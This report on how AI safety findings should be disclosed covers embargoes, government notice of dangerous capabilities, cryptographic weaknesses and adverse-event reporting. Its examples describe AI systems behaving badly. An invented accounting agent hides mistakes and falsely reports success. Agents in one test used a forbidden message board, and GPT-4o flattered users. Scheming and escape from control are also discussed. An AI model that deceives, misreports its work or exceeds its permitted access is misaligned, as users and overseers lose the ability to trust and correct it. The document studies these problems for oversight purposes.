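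A scale for dispositions would need to account for how often the behaviour occurs, how many tasks people give the model, how much harm each case does and how likely someone is to notice in time. The FLARE-AI form covers part of this. It has separate questions about individual and societal harm because researchers told its developers that flattery might seem minor for one person but serious across a whole society.

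Developers usually grade reports about their own models and have a reason to grade them leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to publish their grading criteria and let finders appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such decisions in published statistics. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has an interest in outside testing, but that doesn't remove the developers' conflict of interest.

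### Ending an embargo without a patch

For ordinary software, secrecy can end when users have a patch. If no patch will ever exist, a developer could always argue that publication would still help attackers. Longpre and Appel would have their coordination centre set the period of secrecy for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period, while keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

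Both proposals still need a standard for deciding when a finding without a fix is ready for publication. For a dangerous capability, a coordinator could reasonably accept any of these:

1. The developer has restricted the capability, and independent testers have checked the restriction.
2. Likely targets have received a private warning and had time to protect themselves.
3. Secrecy no longer helps, because the finding has leaked, other people have made it independently, or other widely available tools can do the same thing.
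4. A fixed deadline has passed.

The first condition can be met quickly for a hosted model. Anthropic took about two and a half weeks to build a filter for Fable 5 that satisfied US officials. The second may take much longer, since hospitals or water companies cannot replace equipment in a few weeks. CNAS recommends responding to a serious jailbreak with better cybersecurity for likely targets as well as a patch. For an open-weight model, the first condition may never be met, so the second matters more.

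The third condition should follow the severity assessment. When capability gain falls to zero because attackers have equally good tools, secrecy about the model does little for defenders. The deadline prevents a developer from delaying forever, but its passing does not make anyone safer. A warning about the capability should therefore be published at the deadline, while the method stays secret until one of the other conditions applies. An extension should require evidence, such as a schedule for protecting particular systems, and not just a statement that the finding is dangerous.

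A report about an agent's disposition, such as a tendency to deceive, should usually stay private only while the developer checks it, because the agent's users remain exposed in the meantime.

The published notice would also differ from the curl advisory. It should give the model version, the test date, the tools and instructions the model had, and how often the behaviour occurred. For a capability, it should also name the tools the model was compared with. Users or likely targets should be told what they can do now. Cattell and colleagues recommend keeping the data from accepted reports and repeating the tests, because a problem can return in a later version. A coordinator could update the notice after each new test instead of marking it closed.

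### Two sample reports

Filling in a form for two invented findings shows where the existing fields fail. The fields come from FLARE-AI and the other forms in its survey. The first finding is that Model A, a hosted model, can break into hospital record systems. The second is that Model B, an accounting agent, sometimes hides its mistakes.

| Field | Model A: dangerous capability | Model B: misaligned disposition | Does the field work? |
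|---|---|---|---|
| System | Version 3, used through the developer's website | Version 2, with access to a company's accounts | Yes |
| Description | Broke into 12 of 40 simulated hospital networks | Invented an entry and reported success in 30 of 3,000 simulated tasks | Yes, if it includes the number of trials |
| Policy violated | None, since the model card lists security testing as an intended use | The developer's rule that the model must be honest | Fails for A |
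| Steps to reproduce | Run the model on the simulated networks | Run all 3,000 tasks, since one task may show nothing | Partly fails for B |
| Possible use by an attacker | Stealing patient records | None known | Fails for B if compulsory |
| Harm so far | None known | None known, but users may not have noticed | Unreliable for B |
| Severity on Anthropic's scale | Probably high for capability gain, until other tools catch up | Zero | Needs a date for A, fails for B |
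| Underlying cause | General skill at programming | Unknown to an outside tester | Fails for both |
| Recommended fix | No clean fix; vet users and protect hospitals | Check entries against bank records; try retraining | Fails for both if it means a patch |
| Other systems affected | Probably other advanced models | Unknown until other developers run the test | Incomplete for both |
| Planned publication | When hospitals have had time to prepare | When the developer has checked the report | Works only with conditions as well as a date |

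The first problem with the report on Model A is that the model violated no policy. It did what its developer advertised, and the danger comes from who might use it and how poorly hospitals protect their systems. A disclosure form that required a policy violation would exclude the report. It would be better for the form to let the reporter name the likely targets and explain what the model adds to existing tools.

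Model B clearly violates a policy, but its developer may have trouble confirming the report because the agent misbehaved in only 1% of tasks. If the developer tried 100 similar tasks, it would have about a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, and might honestly conclude that the report was wrong. Model A succeeded in 30% of trials, so ten attempts would show the capability at least once about 97% of the time. OpenAI accepts reports of some attacks that hijack its agents only if the attacks work at least half the time. That threshold does not apply to every safety report, but if it did, it would exclude both findings.

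Academics told Longpre and colleagues that people outside a company usually can't tell whether a behaviour came from the training data, user feedback or hidden instructions. The field for the underlying cause should therefore be optional, and the developer should add to it after investigating.

Checking a repair to Model B would take about as much testing as finding the problem did. Suppose the developer retrains the model and says that it now invents entries in fewer than one task in 1,000. To be 95% confident of that, the coordinator would need to run about 3,000 new tasks without finding an invented entry. The result would apply only to accounting work similar to the tested tasks.

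## When should governments be told of a dangerous capability that has no fix?

If a developer learns that its model can break into hospital record systems, it can restrict the model, but it can't protect the hospitals and may not know which are most exposed. A government is better placed to help them because it already regulates hospitals, banks and water companies, and its security agencies can warn them privately. Telling a government about a dangerous capability that has no fix can still give people time to protect whatever the capability threatens.

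Early notice is most urgent when the targets are slow to protect and attackers will soon have the capability. Suppose criminals will have a similar model in 12 months. If hospitals need 18 months to replace weak systems, they will be exposed for six months even if the developer reports the capability at once, and for ten months if it waits four months. If hospitals need only six months, the same delay does no harm, because they will still be ready two months before the criminals.

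### From finder to defender

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted the software routine to this purpose after interviewing 66 experts. (Joe O'Brien, the lead author, is not the O'Brien who led the data-filtering experiments in *Deep Ignorance*.) Their process has five steps:

1. A finder discovers the capability. This could be the developer, a testing company, an independent researcher or a government laboratory.
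2. The finder reports it to the developer and to a coordinator, preferably inside the government.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders.
4. The defenders check the finding and act on it. They include the agencies responsible for the threatened sector, AI companies, and others such as cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order.
5. The public learns of the capability after the defenders have had as much time as possible.

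In the curl case, the project could write the whole repair itself. When a dangerous capability has no fix, the developer is one of several defenders, and often not the main one. A government agency might order tests of similar models to see whether the capability is widespread, ask DNA firms to screen orders more carefully, or warn allied governments. A cloud provider could refuse to host the model.

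Notifying governments works only if attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Both conditions can fail soon after a developer publishes a model's weights, so the developer of an open-weight model has to notify governments before release.

In one of the paper's two worked scenarios, a company finds partway through training that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which informs CISA. CISA repeats the tests, finds the results alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws in several sectors so that infrastructure owners can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

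The good outcome depends on that year. In late 2026, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, according to a source in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Agencies that took several weeks to confirm a finding could use up much of a 90-day lead.

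O'Brien, Ee and colleagues named four gaps that hindered disclosure to governments in 2024. The evaluation gap was that tests could miss dangerous capabilities, a test built for one company's model might not work on another's, and experts disagreed about which capabilities were dangerous enough to report. The reporting gap came from the risks of disclosure. Companies feared that officials would leak trade secrets, a tester whose model derived classified nuclear information could face criminal charges, and employees who had signed confidentiality agreements had no whistleblower protection. The coordination gap was the lack of an agency responsible for sorting reports and passing them on, although a bureau of the Commerce Department collected some compulsory ones. The defence gap was that no one was clearly responsible for some risks, especially deception and autonomy (a model acting for long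 periods without human direction).

A law could close the reporting and coordination gaps fairly quickly by naming a coordinator and protecting people who report to it. The defence gap is harder, because someone must first work out what an agency would do with a report.

### Who else should hear

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report more than individual findings. Governments would receive everything reported, including descriptions of current and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the parts about risks, harms and safeguards, such as test results, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities.

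Under a reciprocity rule, a developer would receive reports only if it also contributed them, which gives companies a reason to join. The rule makes sense for information that is mainly useful to competitors, such as a testing method, but it works less well for urgent warnings, because a developer outside the scheme may be running the least protected model. A coordinator could sensibly apply the rule to detailed results and still send basic warnings to everyone.

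The recipients do not include hospitals or software maintainers, which would have to rely on governments to pass warnings on. Kolt and colleagues say a government body that receives reports should be able to keep secrets and understand the findings, have the authority and resources to respond, and act impartially. They admit that few governments yet meet all four requirements, and suggest that different agencies could handle different subjects. They also acknowledge that the line between commercial secrets and safety information is blurred. A new training method may be both, and a company could use that ambiguity to withhold it from other developers.

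### Warnings before the capability is complete

Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's models for scheming, argued in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) that developers should notify governments earlier. They break each dangerous capability into precursors, the lesser abilities a model is likely to develop first, and sort these into zones by how close they are to a red line. A developer would report each precursor as soon as its own tests revealed it, before releasing the model. National AI safety institutes would receive the reports, protect them more strictly as the model approached the red line, and share them with institutes in other countries.

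For hacking, an early zone might contain models that can explain a known flaw, a later zone models that can write an exploit for it, and the last zone models that can break into a defended network unaided. An agency that learned a model had reached the middle zone could start protecting hospitals before any model reached the last. But progress may not be gradual enough for this to work. Performance on the Firefox test jumped so much from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview that a scheme waiting for a model halfway between them would have given no warning. Many precursors are also ordinary skills, such as good programming, and an agency that receives a report about every competent model may stop reading the reports.

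Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) adds an obligation to pause research. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, which pause related work. They then analyse the capability, take precautions and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, from a voluntary one that relies on public pressure to one required by law.

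A pause gives defenders more time if the participants are the only ones close to the capability. If an outsider is just behind, the participants give up some of their lead and defenders gain little time. The scheme also discourages honest reporting, because a company that reports a problem stops its own work as well as its rivals'. Competitors that agree to halt work together may also break antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett consider one of the main obstacles.

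### What governments have asked for

| Arrangement | What triggers notice | Who receives it | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of October 2023 | Training that uses more than 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department | It was, until January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Yes |
| US order of June 2026 | A result on a classified test of hacking ability | NSA and other agencies | No |

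President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about the models' training, who held their parameters and how they performed in safety tests. The reporting threshold was lower, at 10²³ training operations, for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The EU's duty remains. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the legal test for high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model meets it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, although the company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice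 promise a further report on each such model's risks and safeguards when they bring it to market. (Separate duties apply once a model has caused serious harm.)

If notice depends on the number of operations used in training, a developer knows that number before training starts and can't delay notice by testing slowly. But the count shows only that a model is large. A hospital regulator can't learn from it whether the model can break into hospital computer systems, and a rule based on it may miss a smaller model that can. The 2023 order came closer to requiring a capability report because it also required test results.

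Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ties early government access to a model's measured hacking ability. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of that ability. The director of the NSA, which both breaks codes and protects government communications, decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and nothing in that part of the order authorises a licensing requirement. The order's fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

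Thirty days is enough for the NSA to test a model and for agencies to start on the most serious flaws it finds. It is far too short for a water company to replace its equipment, so the notice helps most where the people responsible can patch quickly. The order also created a clearing house, which the Treasury helps to run, to check software flaws and organise patches. It handles individual flaws that models discover, whereas the coordinator O'Brien, Ee and colleagues had in mind would handle reports about the models themselves.

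### When the developer picks the defenders

Before that order, Anthropic had arranged its own early warning through the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. As in the 2024 hacking scenario, the developer recognised the capability before general release, and defenders used the model to find and repair flaws. The main difference from that scenario was that Anthropic chose the defenders.

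OpenAI did something similar in September. It announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would have access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A developer can act faster than a government and knows its model better, so this approach is sensible when the main remedy is to patch software. However, a developer is likely to think first of large technology companies, which already have good security staff. A rural hospital may never hear that it could apply. The June order partly corrects this by directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But a hospital without security staff will also need someone to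 do the repairs.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

The hardest case so far concerns encryption, which protects things such as web traffic and bank transfers. In July 2026 Anthropic published two findings its researchers made with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected systems in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk.

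Later findings did affect systems in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no vendor can patch them, just as nobody could patch SHA-1. But the affected cryptography can be replaced with post-quantum cryptography, which NIST has standardised to resist future quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics and doesn't share these weaknesses. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

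This case involves both a weakness in widely used mathematics and an AI capability for finding more of them. Users can eventually avoid the weakness by changing their encryption, but the capability will remain, and other developers' models may soon have it. The two companies told the US government about the findings and restricted access to them. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

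The notice led to action. Private talks had been going on since the summer (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). On 2 December, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA said in a joint public statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and Google and Mozilla also sped up theirs.

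A private warning to the likely targets might suit a threat to hospitals, but it could not have reached everyone here because almost every organisation uses encryption. Swire's reasoning about software with many scattered users applies, so somebody had to warn the public. But officials didn't name the affected methods. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that this left people to work from rumours, and fears a hurried upgrade that costs more and breaks important systems. Reuters reports that the announcement triggered a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

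Withholding the method of attack was reasonable, because defenders don't need it to change their encryption. Withholding the names of the affected encryption methods is harder to justify, because an organisation with hundreds of systems needs to know which are weak to decide which to move first. The delay also creates a risk that a software embargo usually doesn't, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once an attack exists. A later upgrade can't protect those messages.

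### The request to stop looking

Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's had practically stopped in November. VandeHei is less sure that all the labs complied, and the joint statement of 5 December did not mention a pause. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing such sensitive work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements.

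The NSA's request resembles coordinated pausing but lacks important parts of it. The antitrust problem is probably smaller because a government agency made the request. But nobody has published the safety thresholds that the labs must meet before they resume, and critics cannot tell whether the pause is meant to last weeks or years.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts that companies should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, with time to prepare a response, but she objects to slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so research that finds weaknesses also helps cryptographers develop stronger methods. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded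 a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

Matthew Green, another cryptographer, had argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is in the middle of choosing and adopting new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). For example, Mythos Preview exposed HAWK's weakness before the world had come to rely on the scheme.

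The best argument for the pause is that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress, which VandeHei reports is a fear among intelligence officials. American research would then bring an attack closer, however carefully the labs handled disclosure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also defended the government's role, arguing that encryption is a special case in which the government should decide who sees what.

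One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. For a rough comparison of the risks, suppose a foreign lab is 90 days behind on this research too, and keeps working. Without a pause, defenders get 90 days' warning of the next weakness, or none if someone steals the result immediately. With a 60-day pause, they get 30 days' warning, even if the labs use the time to make theft impossible. On these assumptions, the pause helps only if the chance of theft without it was more than two in three. If the foreign lab were two years behind, the same pause would take away only a small part of the defenders' warning, and a much smaller risk of theft could justify it.

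Some findings help defenders more than others, which the calculation doesn't take into account. Officials have already told organisations to replace their old encryption, so another weakness in the old methods would add urgency but wouldn't change the advice. A weakness in the new methods would matter far more, because organisations are moving to them. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. According to Goldwasser, the attack it describes would need a quantum computer of astronomical size, so it doesn't threaten systems in use. A more practical attack might exist, and it would be much better to find it before the move than afterwards. If the NSA wants to limit research, it should therefore at least leave the labs free to test the replacements.

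### Leaks and codebreakers

A report to a government may pass through several agencies, any of which could leak it. Even good protective advice can reveal a secret. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which methods the NSA advised people to replace. According to Soghoian, he inferred that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of encryption, that works on ordinary computers. The inference may be wrong, but it shows that officials can't give specific advice and keep the finding completely secret. The best they can do is prepare a public warning before they issue the advice.

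A government may also want to use the finding. The NSA gathers intelligence by breaking codes, so a weakness that endangers the public may be valuable to it. The US has a process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws its agencies find, but Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover the mathematics of cryptography. In 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious software flaw, for at least two years and had exploited it. The NSA denied this. Outsiders likewise can't tell whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses the AI companies found.

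In this case the NSA publicly urged people to change their encryption, which would make any such knowledge less useful to it. That is some evidence of good faith, though the agency also has its own networks to protect. A safer arrangement would not depend on good faith. The labs reported their progress to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, as well as to the NSA. A developer could go further and give the government a fixed deadline for a public warning, as in any other embargo. The agency would then have time to prepare but could not keep the weakness for itself indefinitely.

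### Unequal treatment and concealment

VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, mostly out of public view. Some of these decisions may have been wise, but outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same standard to companies they like and companies they are fighting. Officials were fighting Anthropic when they forced Fable 5 offline. Soghoian makes a different objection to the NSA's proposed restrictions, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Foreign companies could continue the work, and some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own discoveries if these were classified.

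Unequal treatment also encourages concealment. If a report may lead to a pause or a ban, a developer has a reason to test less thoroughly, or to describe the result as an ordinary improvement in coding. The June order lets developers decide whether to submit a model. Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly reported the cryptographic weaknesses, but they aren't publishing exactly when they found them, so the public can't check that claim.

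A legal duty to report would make it riskier for a company to stay silent, but it can't force the company to discover capabilities it has avoided looking for. Government testers could look for some of them, as AISI does in Britain. Officials could also separate the duty to report from the decision to restrict, so that a report normally leads to help for the targets and a restriction requires published reasons. The government could leave sensitive details out of those reasons and still name the standard it applied.

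### Reports that no agency can act on

A report that a model can hack should clearly go to CISA, which knows how to protect networks, but it isn't obvious who should receive a report that an accounting agent hides its mistakes. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues wanted their reporting system to cover deception, and suggested that developers might also report a model's tendency to cause extreme harm. But if a model escaped control, they expected the developer to be the main responder, because the developer could contain the model or shut it down, while the government agency would mostly monitor the situation.

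The June order does not fill this gap. Its benchmark measures hacking ability, so an agent that deceived its users in every task could fall outside the definition of a covered model if it was poor at hacking. The EU's compute threshold would cover the same model if it was trained with enough compute, whether or not it deceived users.

An agency can still act on such a report if it regulates the field in which the agent is used. A banking supervisor could require banks to check the agent's entries against independent records, and a health regulator could stop hospitals from using the agent to update patient files. A government is also a large customer and could stop using the agent in its own offices. These steps don't require months of secrecy, because no attacker is involved.

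The same criterion can help a developer decide whom to tell first. When OpenAI's staff noticed in late May 2026 that agents were using a forbidden message board, the people who could stop the test were inside the company. A US agency could have asked other developers to look for similar behaviour, which would have been a good reason to tell it. But telling the agency would not have made Hugging Face any safer if OpenAI had let the test continue while it waited for a reply.

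## Would adverse-event reporting suit AI better?

Suppose a company notices that some entries from its AI accounting agent don't match its bank statements. It can't tell whether the model, its instructions or a clerk caused the errors, so it has little to put in a vulnerability report. Regulators of medicines, medical devices and aircraft accept reports this incomplete. They use adverse-event reporting, which means continuously collecting reports of harm or near misses from products in use.

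### Acting before anyone knows the cause

In August 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By early July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of babies whose bowel had folded into itself, causing a dangerous blockage. That month, officials recommended suspending use of the vaccine. Further studies supported a link between the vaccine and the blockages, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October. Scientists still don't fully understand how it caused them.

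Satiro's report on curl identified the faulty lines and included a patch. The people who reported the blocked bowels only had to describe what had happened after a vaccination. Officials then worked out whether the vaccine was probably responsible. They also had no reason to keep the finding secret, since a warning helped parents and gave nobody a new way to cause harm.

Patients and doctors can report a suspected reaction to a medicine, and manufacturers must. Under US rules, a manufacturer's report is not an admission that its product caused the harm. The FDA used to process about six million reports a year, on everything from drugs to animal food, in seven separate databases. In March 2026 it began merging these into one public system that shows reports as they arrive, without identifying patients.

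Manufacturers and importers of medical devices, and facilities such as hospitals that use them, must report certain deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury were it to happen again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act quickly to prevent serious harm to the public.

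Aviation goes further by collecting reports of near misses, a practice prompted by a crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

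Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing anything. The regulator also waives some penalties for people who report, though not for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA's analysts can call people for details about their reports and alert whoever can fix the problem, such as an airport with a confusing runway sign.

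### Finding a pattern

A regulator with millions of reports can't investigate each one, and counting them can mislead. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary drug, illustrates this with two human painkillers. In 2024, paracetamol had 727 reports of adverse reactions and meloxicam had 10, but far more people probably took paracetamol.

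Analysts therefore often compare shares of reports instead. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of a product's reports that concern one kind of harm by the same share for all other products:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports of that harm for the product, and *b* is the number of all other reports for the product. The counts *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers for all other products. The table uses invented figures for an accounting agent that sometimes hides its mistakes.

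| | Concealed mistakes | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | a = 40 | b = 360 | 400 |
| All other AI agents | c = 200 | d = 9,800 | 10,000 |

Concealed mistakes make up 10% of the reports about this agent and 2% of the reports about the others, so the ratio is 5. Under one common rule, a result counts as a signal if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1. The interval here runs from about 3.6 to 6.9, so this result easily counts as a signal.

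A signal justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the product caused the harm. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises analysts to decide whether the individual reports need a closer review, which may lead them to look for other data. It warns that reports can increase because of publicity, growing sales or duplicates. If the investigation supports the signal, a regulator can add a warning to the product's label, restrict who receives it or take it off the market. A regulator of accounting agents could tell customers to check entries against bank statements while the developer was still looking for the cause.

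The ratio can't show how often a harm happens, because it leaves out how much people use each product. Suppose the other agents in the example handled 10 million tasks between them. The accounting agent could then be either better or much worse than the rest:

| | Accounting agent did 4 million tasks | Accounting agent did 200,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Its reports of concealed mistakes per 100,000 tasks | 1 | 20 |
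| The same figure for other agents | 2 | 2 |
| Proportional reporting ratio | 5 | 5 |

In the first case, customers report concealed mistakes half as often as they do for other agents, and the ratio is high only because they seldom complain about anything else. The opposite error is also possible. An agent that drew ten times as many complaints of every kind would have a ratio of 1 for each kind.

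AI developers could fill this gap more easily than drug companies can. A company that runs a model on its own computers can count the tasks the model performs, whereas a drug company knows how many pills it sold but not how many people took them. Nobody can count the tasks performed by all copies of an open-weight model, and the number of downloads is a poor substitute.

### The proposal for AI

In June 2025, a working group set up at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended adverse-event reporting for AI. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), argues that no safety policy can prevent every serious failure, so governments need to learn what happens after release. A regulator that collects reports does not have to predict every kind of harm. Reports from several companies may also reveal a shared weakness that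 none of them would recognise alone.

Under the proposed adverse-event reporting plan, developers would have to report harms and users could choose to. The government would start with a short list of harms and expand it as reports came in, because trivial reports had made useful ones hard to find in earlier systems with broad criteria. It would pass each report to an agency with expertise in the field, which might be able to act under existing law. Reports would be confidential to protect trade secrets, though agencies might share anonymised findings with other developers.

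Bommasani and colleagues also suggest excusing a developer from compulsory reporting if it tests its model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This would weaken the scheme, since the main reason to collect reports is to find what testing missed. For example, OpenAI's standard tests missed GPT-4o's flattery.

Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to cost less than most other kinds of regulation, since companies would report only when something went wrong. The FDA's seven databases cost about $37 million a year to run, but by one estimate they cite, CISA will spend billions of dollars over ten years on administering and reviewing compulsory reports of cyber incidents. They think the benefits are probably much larger than the costs, but a state government that set up only the database would still need to fund the more expensive work of reviewing the reports.

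*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting individual reports about an AI system and analysing them together, and draws on work about the vaccine system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, calls for common standards of monitoring and reporting. It recommends that a first report ask only for what the reporter can reasonably know, with technical details and causes to follow. It cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Developers that relied only on automatic monitors would therefore miss many incidents, even among ordinary service failures.

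### How well reporting has worked

For medicines, the statistics have often provided an earlier warning. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested whether the proportional reporting ratio, applied to old European reports, would have detected reactions earlier than the usual methods. Between September 2003 and March 2007, companies had added 405 medically important reactions to the official descriptions of 191 products. The ratio would have flagged 217 of them earlier, by an average of almost two and a half years. It would have flagged 79 later and missed 109 during the study period. Analysts would have had to assess about seven signals for each early warning. EMA concluded that regulators should use the ratio alongside other methods.

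An average gain of two and a half years is valuable for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades, but developers often replace an AI model within months. AI regulators would need to find signals in weeks. They might manage this for a chatbot with millions of users, but probably not for a specialised agent with a few hundred customers. Combining reports from several versions of a model would give regulators more data, but it could hide a problem that only the newest version has.

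Most drug reactions never reach a regulator. A review of 37 studies from 12 countries found that the typical reporting system missed 94% of them, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin blister and peel off, is often fatal. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a study of 674 cases in Canada, where the national programme had received reports of only 4%. Low rates are not inevitable, since staff at one Australian hospital had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

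Under-reporting doesn't change the ratio if it affects every product and harm equally. If people report 6% of every harm from every product, for example, all four counts shrink by the same factor. The ratio becomes misleading when people report some products or harms more readily than others.

AI-enabled medical devices are the closest test of how adverse-event reporting works for AI. Babic and colleagues matched 823 such devices to 943 reports that the FDA received from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-sugar monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers caution that these products may not be worse than the others, since their makers may report problems more diligently.

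The reports were often poor. None gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports recorded deaths of people who used the blood-sugar monitor, but one death was unrelated to the device and nothing suggested that the other was connected to it. In another case, a patient's heart scan wrongly came back clear. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

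*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared reports with recalls for 903 AI-enabled devices up to August 2024, using the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries. Neither source had anything on 826 of the devices, yet those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices that were recalled. The absence of reports or notices was therefore poor evidence that a device was safe. Their presence was still informative, since manufacturers recalled 27% of the devices that had a report or notice and fewer than 3% of the rest. Some of those reports may have come from the same events that led to the recalls, so they did not necessarily give early warning.

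The FDA's new platform will make such reports easier to find, but Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that its launch did not change what device companies must submit. The platform alone will not supply the missing dates or data on how often each device is used.

Aviation's confidential scheme has attracted far more willing reporters. NASA had received more than two million reports by the mid-2020s, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people will admit mistakes if they trust the recipient, but weaker evidence that the scheme prevents crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't measure how common near misses are.

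Public databases of AI incidents have much lower participation. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two that accept reports from anyone. In May 2024, one held 905 incidents and the other, the AI Incident Database, held 657. Neither offered an incentive to report, and four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Much of its material came from newspapers, so it would probably never include a case where an AI agent quietly altered a small company's accounts.

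### Visible harms and slow changes

Adverse-event reporting suits AI best when many people experience a harm and can recognise it. Users of GPT-4o could see that the model was flattering them even if they didn't know why, and enough reports would have made it possible to trace the problem to the April update. The same approach would work for an agent that often deletes files or gives dangerous health advice.

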